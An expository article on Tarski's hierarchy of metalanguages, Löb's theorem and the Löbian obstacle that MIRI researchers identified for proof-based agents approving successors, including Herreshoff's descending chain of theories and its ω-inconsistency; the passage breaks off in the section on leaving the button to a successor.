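# Tarski's hierarchy of metalanguages and the Löbian obstacle in tiling agents

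## Tarski's hierarchy of languages and the liar paradox

In logic, a metalanguage is a language used to talk about another language, called the object language. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski built a theory of truth on this distinction in the early 1930s. He proved that a language with ordinary logic and a little arithmetic cannot have a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences, because such a predicate would reproduce the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). A richer metalanguage can have a truth predicate for the object language, but a truth predicate for the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage, and so on. The resulting sequence of languages is Tarski's hierarchy.

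Eighty years later, a similar hierarchy appeared in research on artificial agents. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent that acts only on what it can prove could approve building a successor that reasons the same way and can approve its own successor in turn. They called this tiling. Because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, such an agent seems able to trust only successors with weaker theories than its own. This is the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to avoid it with an infinite descending sequence of theories. Tarski's hierarchy has a lowest level, so much of the comparison concerns what happens when a hierarchy has none.

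### The liar in three lines

Tarski lectured on truth in Warsaw and Lvov in 1930 and published his monograph in Polish in 1933, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. His later summary for philosophers, Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, begins with an example: the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On the left stands a name of the sentence, on the right the sentence itself. The general pattern is the T-schema:

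'S' is true if and only if S.

By Tarski's standard, a definition of truth for a language is adequate if every equivalence of this form follows from it. Each equivalence is a partial definition of truth, giving the conditions under which one sentence is true.

For a small enough language, one can write out the definition of truth in full. In *Truth and Proof*, a 1969 article for general readers, Tarski imagines a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences, none of which contains the word "true". If the first sentence is "Snow is white", the definition says that a sentence x of the fragment is true if and only if x is the first sentence and snow is white, or x is the second sentence and so on, down to the thousandth. The definition has all 1,000 sentences as proper parts, so it cannot be one of them and must belong to a larger language.

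Trouble starts when a language has the word "true" for its own sentences. Let s be the sentence "The sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true", and suppose that s stands on line 31 of page 347. Tarski's derivation then runs:

1. 's' is true if and only if the sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true. (This is the T-schema for s.)
2. The sentence on line 31 of page 347 is s. (One looks at the page.)
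3. So 's' is true if and only if 's' is not true.

In classical logic, s is either true or not true. Each case implies the other, so s is both. A theory that contains a contradiction like this proves every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* illustrates this by inferring "s or 1 + 1 = 3" from s, and then 1 + 1 = 3 from that and "not s".

Treating s as neither true nor false does not resolve the paradox. If s is neither, then it is not true, which is the content of s, and the argument starts again. The same approach does help with "this sentence is false", at least at first.

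Avoiding the paradox therefore requires giving up the T-schema for all sentences of the language, self-reference, or classical logic. Tarski kept classical logic and gave up what he called semantically closed languages, which contain names for their own sentences and a truth predicate for them, and in which all the T-equivalences can be asserted. He did not think this showed that English is inconsistent, since nobody has specified exactly what the sentences of English are or which of them one may assert.

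### Sentences as numbers

Line 2 depends on an accident of printing, but Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that self-reference can also arise in a language that is only about numbers. Each symbol of the language of arithmetic gets a two-digit number, say 11 for "0" and 12 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" becomes 111211, and every other sentence likewise becomes a number, called its code. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. Facts about the shape of sentences then become facts about numbers, which arithmetic can express.

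The diagonal lemma turns this into self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference* states the lemma for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and any theory that extends it: for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

1. Define an operation sub on numbers. To find sub(n), take the formula with code n, put the numeral for n in place of its variable x, and take the code of the result. A computer could do this, so arithmetic can express it.
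2. Given φ(x), form the formula φ(sub(x)). Let b be its code.
3. Put b for x in that formula. The result is φ(sub(b)), and this is the sentence ψ.
4. Now work out sub(b). The formula with code b is φ(sub(x)), and with b in place of x it becomes φ(sub(b)), which is ψ. So sub(b) is ⌜ψ⌝.
5. PA can carry out this calculation, and therefore proves that ψ holds if and only if φ(⌜ψ⌝) does.

The sentence ψ refers to itself only indirectly, by describing how to compute a number that is ψ's own code. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) concluded that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic itself, so banning them does not solve the liar paradox.

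Tarski's undefinability theorem, which has a short proof, states that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of that language. Here, a sentence is true if it holds for the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. The axioms of PA also hold in other structures, which begin with the standard numbers but contain further elements larger than all of them.

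If a formula True(x) of arithmetic defined truth for the sentences of arithmetic, then True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ would be correct for every such sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x), which means "x is not the code of a true sentence", yields a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). But the T-schema for λ is True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, so True(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it does not. This is impossible because True(⌜λ⌝) would be an ordinary statement about whole numbers, so there is no such formula.

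The liar paradox, which seemed disastrous in English, becomes a proof by contradiction in arithmetic. It refutes only the assumption that arithmetic can define truth for all its own sentences at once. Arithmetic can still define truth for its sentences up to any fixed degree of complexity.

### One level above another

Truth for arithmetic therefore has to be defined outside the language of arithmetic. In Kripke's notation, L0 is a language with no truth predicate, L1 has a truth predicate for L0, L2 has one for L1, and so on. "Object language" and "metalanguage" are relative terms, so L1 is the metalanguage of L0 and the object language of L2. Tarski required the metalanguage to contain the object language (or a translation of it) along with names for its sentences, and to be "essentially richer", for instance by having variables of a higher logical type. If one could translate the metalanguage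 into the object language, the liar paradox would recur there.

In Tarski's hierarchy, the analogue of the liar sentence is true rather than paradoxical. Let L0 be the language of arithmetic, and let L1 add a predicate, True₁, that holds of exactly the codes of true L0 sentences. By the diagonal lemma, L1 contains a sentence λ₁ equivalent to ¬True₁(⌜λ₁⌝). Because λ₁ contains True₁, it is a sentence of L1 but not of L0, so True₁(⌜λ₁⌝) is false and λ₁ is true. Deriving a contradiction would also require True₁(⌜λ₁⌝) ↔ λ₁, but the T-schema for True₁ covers only L0 sentences. The truth of λ₁ can be asserted in L2 as True₂(⌜λ₁⌝). The same argument applies at every higher level, because no language in the hierarchy has the truth predicate a real liar would need, one that covers the sentence in which it occurs.

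The truth predicate for each language belongs to the language above it, so nobody working in Ln can assert in Ln that the sentences of Ln are true. Evaluating a sentence of Ln involves removing its truth predicates one at a time, which takes at most n steps. To find out whether "'0 = 0' is true₁" is true₂, one removes the outer predicate, then the inner one, and is left with 0 = 0, which contains no truth predicate and which arithmetic can settle. By contrast, the sentence "this sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, but anyone who tries to evaluate it goes round in a circle. Kripke calls such sentences ungrounded. He also pointed out that one can construct an infinite descending sequence of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, that has no L0 at the bottom.

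### Truth, proof and soundness

Unlike truth, provability in PA can be defined in L0. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and checking such a list is mechanical. L0 therefore has a formula for "some number codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x". Tarski concluded that the set of codes of provable sentences differs from the set of codes of true ones, because arithmetic can define the first but not the second. Every provable sentence is true, since the axioms of PA are true and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so some true sentences of arithmetic must have no proof in PA. Adding axioms does not change this, because the argument works for any theory that contains arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

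A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if its arithmetical theorems are all true of the standard numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but the converse fails. For example, take PA and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", meaning that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. If the new theory proved a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency. Given that PA is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. The new theory is therefore consistent, but its added axiom is false because no such proof exists. Its axioms hold only in nonstandard models, where the "code" of the supposed proof is larger than every standard number and corresponds to no finite proof. Someone reasoning in this theory would never reach a contradiction but would still be wrong about what PA proves, so consistency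 alone is not enough reason to rely on another reasoner's theorems.

L0 cannot express the soundness of PA in a single sentence because it has no word for "true". The closest it comes is the soundness schema, the infinite list of all sentences "if PA proves φ, then φ". L1 can express it in one sentence, "every theorem of PA is true₁". Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, describes the theory that proves this sentence. The theory extends PA with axioms that give truth conditions for each form of sentence. An equation is true if its two sides have the same value, "not φ" is true if φ is not, "φ and ψ" is true if both are, "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every numeral n, and similarly for the remaining cases. The theory also allows mathematical induction for formulas that contain the truth predicate.

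The proof is by induction on the number of lines in a derivation. The basic axioms of PA are true by the clauses just given. PA's induction axioms are also true, though proving this already requires induction for the truth predicate. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of every proof in PA is true, and so is every theorem. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it, and PA is therefore consistent.

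That last statement is purely arithmetical, a claim about which numbers code proofs, and PA could not prove it. Adding a truth predicate has therefore produced new theorems of arithmetic, but only because induction was extended to formulas containing the predicate. If one keeps the truth axioms but restricts induction to formulas without it, the theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA did not already prove. Glanzberg stresses that the gain is limited even with full induction, since the enlarged theory is only as strong as a fairly weak form of second-order arithmetic and, like PA, cannot prove its own soundness. Proving that requires moving up another level in the hierarchy.

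### Nixon and Dean

The best-known objection to the hierarchy is that ordinary English has one word "true", with no subscripts to mark levels. A defender can say that speakers attach a subscript tacitly, but Kripke replied that they are often in no position to choose one. In one of his examples, someone says that all of Richard Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. The speaker must choose a level above every one of those statements, without knowing how many of them were themselves about who had lied.

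A harder case arises when Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion. If a statement can concern the truth only of statements at lower levels, then each assertion must be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet the facts may settle whether each assertion is true. Suppose Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate, and it was true. Then Nixon's assertion is false, whether or not Dean's is true. Dean's assertion is true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, and false otherwise.

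Kripke's theory has a single truth predicate, at first undefined for every sentence. The construction labels sentences true or false once their values are settled, uses those labels to settle further sentences that mention truth, and repeats until a stage adds nothing new. Nixon's and Dean's statements get truth values this way, but the liar never does. Tarski's finite levels reappear inside the construction as restricted versions of the single predicate. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", because it still takes a metalanguage to say that the liar is not true.

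One defence of hierarchies answers the charge that Tarski's levels are merely a device for blocking paradox. On this view, calling a sentence true means comparing it with the part of the world it is about, which requires a standpoint from which both are in view. If a sentence is only about its own truth, there is nothing to compare it with. This gives a reason for the levels, but it does not help with Nixon and Dean, whose assertions are connected to plenty of facts.

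Glanzberg does better on that point because he accepts the case as decisive against Tarski's fixed levels. He proposes much coarser levels, each large enough to contain a whole Kripke-style construction. Nixon's and Dean's statements can then get their truth values within one level, and a speaker moves up only when reflecting on how that level works, as in the remark that the liar is not true. This seems right for everyday speech. The objection has little force against formal theories of arithmetic anyway, since whoever sets up the theories decides in advance which one is about which.

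A remaining objection is that truth is one concept, while a hierarchy offers many. Glanzberg responds by comparing truth with proof. Anyone who accepts PA is implicitly committed to its soundness, and can make that commitment explicit by adding the soundness schema for PA as new axioms. One can repeat this step for the stronger theory, and so on without end, producing a hierarchy of increasingly strong theories. Few would infer that there are infinitely many concepts of arithmetical proof. Glanzberg grants that the parallel is imperfect, since all these theories share the language of arithmetic, whereas each step in Tarski's hierarchy introduces a new language.

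## Löb's theorem and trust between agents

A mathematician who accepts PA can move to a theory that asserts PA's soundness, but an agent that acts only on proofs in one fixed theory cannot make such a move. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on such agents came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Yudkowsky announced it in a 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

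### A parent, a successor and two registers

The parent agent, A1, has a goal G and acts in a simple deterministic world that it knows completely. It reasons in a theory T and performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. In the paper's example, G is for two registers to hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. A1 can write 2 and 6 into the registers itself, since T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

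A1 can also build a second agent, A0, and leave the registers to it. Nobody would bother for so easy a problem, but the example stands in for cases where A0 is faster or better at finding solutions. Suppose A0 has the same goal, theory and rule for acting. For any action b open to A0, write b → G for "if A0 does b, then G holds". A1 can read A0's design and would like to reason as follows:

1. If A0 does b, then T proves b → G. (A0's design allows no other actions.)
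2. If T proves b → G, then b → G.
3. So if A0 does b, then G holds.

Line 1 concerns only the existence of a proof, while line 3 concerns the registers. Line 2 connects them, and it is an instance of the soundness schema for T. Without it, A1 knows that A0 will write only numbers that T proves to have the right sum and product, but cannot conclude that they will have the right sum and product. (A0 might also do nothing. The model allows for this by counting an outcome in which nothing important changes as acceptable.)

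A1 would not need line 2 if it ran A0's program in advance, saw that A0 would write 2 and 6, and checked those numbers itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their "Vingean principle", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. An agent gains little from building a successor meant to be smarter than itself if it can predict the successor's every action. A1 may therefore prove general statements about all of A0's actions, such as that A0's motors move only after a checker has accepted a proof, but it may not simulate A0 to find out its next action.

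The successor can also be a later version of the same agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats future versions of an agent as an ordinary part of its environment. An agent deciding whether to rewrite its own program then faces the same question as A1.

### The theorem and its proof

Write □φ for "T proves φ", which is a statement of arithmetic about the codes of proofs. Löb's theorem holds for every theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list:

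If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ, an instance of its own soundness schema, only when it also proves φ. This may be surprising, because a mathematician can say of an open conjecture that a proof would settle it.

The proof uses three facts about □:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite list, and T can verify that the list is a proof.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
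- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the reasoning behind (a).

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence σ such that T proves σ ↔ (□σ → φ). Roughly, σ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. σ → (□σ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(σ → (□σ → φ)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □σ → □(□σ → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □σ → (□□σ → □φ), from line 3 by (b) again.
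5. □σ → □□σ, by (c).
6. □σ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, which we assumed T proves.
8. □σ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. σ, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □σ, from line 9 by (a).
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before it holds for any φ whatever.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. The sentence "T does not prove 0 = 1" expresses T's consistency. Since T disproves 0 = 1, this sentence is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved it, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

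In A1's case, φ is b → G. Let b be the action of writing 0 in both registers, which cannot achieve G. If T proved "if T proves b → G, then b → G", it would also prove b → G, and hence that A0 does not write two zeros. A1 might find such a proof by tracing A0's program, but the Vingean principle excludes that kind of prediction. A designer also cannot give T its own soundness schema as axioms, because the resulting theory would prove every sentence.

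A1 can still accept a proof that A0 shows it, because A1 can check the proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself. The difficulty concerns proofs that A0 has not yet found.

### Successors on lower levels

A1 can trust A0 if A1's theory is stronger. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. The schema has to cover formulas with a variable, so for each formula φ(x) it includes the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 reasons in T, the missing step is an axiom of A1's theory, so A1 can build A0. T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on.

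An agent that uses T+100 can thus build one that uses T+99, which can build one that uses T+98. After 100 generations, the resulting agent uses only T and cannot approve a successor that also uses T.

Choosing a successor with a different theory S that is at least as strong as T does not help. Suppose T proves the soundness schema for S and also proves that S has all of T's theorems. Then, for every φ, T proves that if T proves φ, so does S, and that if S proves φ, then φ. T therefore proves □φ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. This argument requires T to *prove* that S has all of T's theorems, and the endless descending chain avoids the inconsistency by not meeting that requirement.

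Starting at an infinite level fails too. Let T+ω be the theory with all the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. It proves the soundness schema for each T+n, but not its own. An agent with T+ω can therefore choose a successor with T+n for any finite n, say a billion, and after that at most a billion generations remain. Agents with T+ω+1 can build agents with T+ω, and the hierarchy continues through the larger ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors still ends, however large the first ordinal is.

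For practical purposes, trust that extends through a billion generations of agents may be enough. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grant-maker commissioned while deciding whether to fund MIRI, suggested adding soundness axioms up to any finite depth. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) granted that this helps "in a sense". But he replied that MIRI wanted to know why its best models of abstract reasoning break down when they refer to themselves, which adding finitely many axioms doesn't explain. MIRI had no actual arithmetical agents for which it needed to choose a depth.

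The descent also loses mathematical knowledge, as Goodstein sequences show. To build one, we write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. We replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and continue in this way. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, reaching 0 only after more than 10^100,000,000 steps.

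Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. For any particular n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, and it even proves that it has such a proof for every n. But PA cannot prove from this that the sequence reaches 0 for every n. The soundness schema allows that step, so PA+1 proves the general statement.

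Suppose a program computes the Goodstein sequence of any number a user enters, and then fills the registers correctly. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove in advance that the program always finishes. Its successor, which uses PA, can prove this for each number separately but cannot approve the program for all numbers at once. Each later generation likewise loses theorems that its parent could prove, including the consistency of its own theory, which is a poor outcome for agents that are supposed to improve themselves.

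### How far the two hierarchies match

Tarski's undefinability theorem and Löb's theorem both rest on the diagonal lemma. In an interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*), Benja Fallenstein, who took part in MIRI's workshops, lists Löb's theorem with Tarski's theorem and Turing's halting problem as "diagonalization" arguments. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use Tarski's method directly when they prove their endless chain consistent by working in a theory that has a truth predicate for T. Matching the two hierarchies level by level, however, is only an analogy.

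Tarski's hierarchy resembles the rising hierarchy in that one can establish the soundness of each level from the level above. A theory that has a truth predicate for arithmetic, and induction for that predicate, proves every axiom of PA+1, so a step up Tarski's hierarchy yields at least as much arithmetic as a step up the rising hierarchy.

The two theorems restrict different things, however. Tarski's theorem rules out any definition of truth within arithmetic, whereas provability in T is definable there, and Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about it. If a truth predicate satisfying the full T-schema replaces □ in the proof of Löb's theorem, line 7 no longer needs to be assumed, and the proof yields every sentence φ.

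The lowest level is useful in Tarski's hierarchy because evaluating a sentence always ends there, but it is a problem for agents. They move down the rising hierarchy with each generation, and an agent at the lowest level has no successor it can trust.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the difficulty to stop anyone from building AI. In his announcement, Yudkowsky called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who could not give it would be confused about chess.

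A commenter on the announcement found the choice of model arbitrary, arguing that one could just as well study self-improvement in the Chinese economy or in a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that proof-based agents might be one of 10^10 equally plausible models. The reply was that a precise model at least lets people say where it fails. This model relies on proofs staying valid when new information arrives, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. The reply defends the paper as a starting point but gives no reason to think that later AI systems will resemble the model.

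The main argument for proofs is that risk accumulates over many rewrites. Fallenstein noted that a system that rewrites itself a billion times would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through safely if its error rate were below one in 100 billion per rewrite, though the rate need not be quite so low at every step. This calculation assumes that the system cannot repair a bad rewrite later. Testing cannot establish error rates anywhere near that low. Yudkowsky argues that proofs add no new risk at each step: if the axioms are true, so are all the conclusions, and a false axiom is a single mistake made at the start.

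Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would first try martingales, statistical processes that can keep the total risk of failure bounded over very long periods. Fallenstein agreed that they offer this kind of flexibility. But most steps would still require extreme confidence, and nobody can test in advance what a young system will do after it has become far more capable.

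People rely on their own future reasoning without proving it sound. Fallenstein replied that people have never changed themselves very deeply, and that the changes they do make are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. On this view, anyone who wanted to survive a long series of deeper changes with their values intact would end up having a computer check formal proofs. This reply addresses reliability, but it does not show that every reliable reasoner must run into Löb's theorem, and ordinary human reasoning suggests that some kinds do not.

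Software engineers also verify programs routinely, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. They choose designs that they know how to check. For example, they may divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and have a machine examine every transition between them. The Löbian obstacle, however, arises when A1 considers a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and has little to do with obscure programs whose safety nobody can decide. Ordinary verification avoids the obstacle by examining what a particular program does. This becomes harder when the program's job is to design another program, which designs another. The builder of the first program cannot know the details of the thousandth, so it would need a general argument that each agent builds only what it has proved safe, together with the soundness schema, which states that what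 an agent has proved safe is safe.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later forum post, accepts the theorem but denies that it creates an obstacle. It argues that any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes, without proof, that its logic is sound, and can extend that assumption to another agent's proofs in the same logic. Commenters asked what such an agent would do differently. A1 may build A0 only if it has a proof that doing so leads to G, and an unstated assumption cannot be a line in a proof. If the designer states the assumption as an axiom, A1 uses T+1 and can trust agents that use T, but not agents that also use T+1. The designer could instead give A1 standing permission to build any agent that uses T. A1 would then rely on the designer's judgement, and the permission would not cover a successor with a better logic. The post does identify a real choice, though, because a designer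 can change either the theory or the rule that connects proofs to actions.

By 2016 MIRI's own researchers conceded much of the practical objection. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the original paper, asked why an agent that cannot formally trust its own reasoning should even believe that its continued existence is valuable. One Open Philanthropy reviewer, who endorsed Christiano's assessment, thought the difficulty was unlikely to be serious for practical AI systems and would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability on the kinds of evidence humans use.

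Soares agreed with most of this and expected that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He disagreed with a second reviewer, who thought the problem irrelevant because real agents would use heuristics. He argued that heuristics that approximate a failing method will probably not work well either. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of system people build first, neither of which Löb's theorem settles. Later work on tiling has largely moved away from proof-based agents, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility.

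## Descending chains of theories without an end

To avoid the lowest level of the rising hierarchy, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a sequence of theories that descends forever. A theory *trusts* another if it proves the other's soundness schema. An endless descending chain, which its inventors call a "waterfall", is an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory trusts the next.

### The simple chain

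The obvious way to build an endless descending chain is to let Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent using T₀ could then build a successor using T₁, which could build a successor using T₂, and so on without end.

This definition looks circular, since it explains each theory by means of another that it has not yet explained. But the diagonal lemma allows a program to refer to its own code. A single program can therefore list the axioms of Tₙ for any given n, including the axioms that mention the program's own output for n + 1. The theories exist, but they are all inconsistent:

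1. The sequence T₁, T₂, T₃... has the same definition as T₀, T₁, T₂..., with every index raised by one.
2. So one can renumber a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and PA proves that T₀ and T₁ have the same theorems.
3. T₀ proves "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", and therefore also "if T₀ proves φ, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, T₀ proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

Line 2 needs proof, because a definition with no starting point might have several solutions, and in some of them T₀ and T₁ might differ. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon 2013) presents a proof, mostly due to Will Sawin, that there is only one solution. Suppose that two sequences U and V both fit the definition, and that PA proves that they agree, meaning that Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems for every n. Uₙ contains PA, so it also proves that they agree. Within Uₙ, the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁ is then equivalent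 to the one for Vₙ₊₁, so Uₙ proves all the axioms of Vₙ. The same holds with U and V exchanged, so the sequences do agree. PA can carry out this reasoning, and therefore proves "if PA proves that the sequences agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree. The renumbered sequence fits the same definition as the original, which gives line 2.

Stiennon also uses the same result to prove inconsistency more quickly. A sequence in which every theory proves every sentence fits the definition, because any theory that trusts an inconsistent theory is itself inconsistent. Only one sequence fits, so the simple chain must be this inconsistent one.

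### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff made the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which is much stronger than PA. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom:

If ψ(n), then for every number x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

A computer can decode any particular n and check whether it is such a proof. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then PA proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on individually. The condition in each Tₙ is therefore met, and Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. But PA cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", because this is equivalent to the consistency of ZF. ZF proves everything that PA does, so ZF would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

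This gap blocks the renumbering argument. Raising every index by one turns ψ(n) into ψ(n + 1), and PA can't treat the two conditions as interchangeable because it can't prove that they are equivalent for every n.

That blocks one route to a contradiction. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives an argument that there are no others, adapted from an earlier proof for Herreshoff's chain. (Fallenstein uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, but the same argument works for ZF.) The argument starts inside ZF by assuming that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose, for example, that the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction were 3, although any real code would be enormous.

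- PA can check that ψ(3) is false. All the extra axioms of T₃ begin "if ψ(3)", so they add nothing, and T₃ has the same theorems as PA.
- ψ(2) is true, so T₂ is PA plus the soundness schema for T₃. This is PA+1.
- In the same way, T₁ is PA+2 and T₀ is PA+3.

The chain down to T₃ would then be PA+3, PA+2, PA+1, PA, which is a finite piece of the rising hierarchy. A different number in place of 3 would give a longer or shorter piece. ZF can define truth for arithmetic and prove that every theorem of every PA+n is true, so it proves that all these theories are consistent. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

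Suppose, reasoning outside ZF, that T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could then check a finite proof of 0 = 1 in T₀. It would therefore prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Hence if ZF is consistent, so is T₀. If Tₙ₊₁ proved 0 = 1, then Tₙ could check that proof and, because it trusts Tₙ₊₁, conclude that 0 = 1. A contradiction anywhere in the chain would therefore make T₀ inconsistent, so if T₀ is consistent, every later theory is too.

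The truth predicate in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own proof applies only to sentences of the base language, as Tarski requires. Both proofs establish the chain's consistency from a higher level of Tarski's hierarchy than that of the theories in the chain.

Theories can descend forever even though ordinals cannot. One way to picture this is to let K be the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, so that T₀ is PA+K, T₁ is PA+(K−1), and so on. If ZF is consistent, no such K exists, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't. Some nonstandard models of arithmetic do contain such a K. It is larger than every standard number, so one can subtract 1 from it forever without reaching a standard number.

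The successors still get weaker. Tₙ proves every theorem of Tₙ₊₁, because one can verify any Tₙ₊₁ proof within Tₙ and then infer its conclusion. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. T₀ is therefore the strongest theory in the chain. The weaker theories still have a purpose, because an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀. Similarly, people still use PA even though PA plus "PA is consistent" is stronger.

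### A false theorem

Fallenstein notes that the repaired theories are consistent but unsound. Each one proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. The first derivation of this drew doubts, but Löb's theorem gives a short one. Let F be the statement "ψ(n) fails for some n", and let A be the statement "every theory in the chain proves F".

1. Suppose that PA proves A. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves F.
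2. Tₙ can then reason as follows. If F is false, ψ(n) holds, so whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is the case, and F is true. So F is true in any event.
3. Line 2 works for every n, so A holds. PA can follow this reasoning, and therefore proves "if PA proves A, then A".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. Since PA is sound, A is true.

So T₀ proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance, and also proves that some instance fails. It never contradicts itself because it does not prove of any particular instance that it fails. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. Gödel had to assume that PA was not ω-inconsistent for his 1931 incompleteness theorem, as the blog post *this statement does not refer to itself* (2011) recounts.

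An agent that uses T₀ will therefore conclude that its line of successors eventually stops. At the first n where ψ(n) failed, Tₙ would be plain PA, and an agent using it could not trust any successor. In fact the line never stops, and each agent checks its own ψ(n) and finds that it holds.

A wrong belief about set theory can cause an agent whose job is to fill two registers to fail. Suppose someone offers the agent a program that searches the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and writes 2 and 6 into the registers as soon as it finds one. T₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the agent's rule allows it to run the program, but the registers will stay empty forever.

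### Leaving the button to a successor

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no condition used in place of ψ(n) can give an endless chain of sound theories. If every theory in an infinite sequence contains PA, has axioms that a computer can list, and trusts the next theory, then the theories cannot all be sound.

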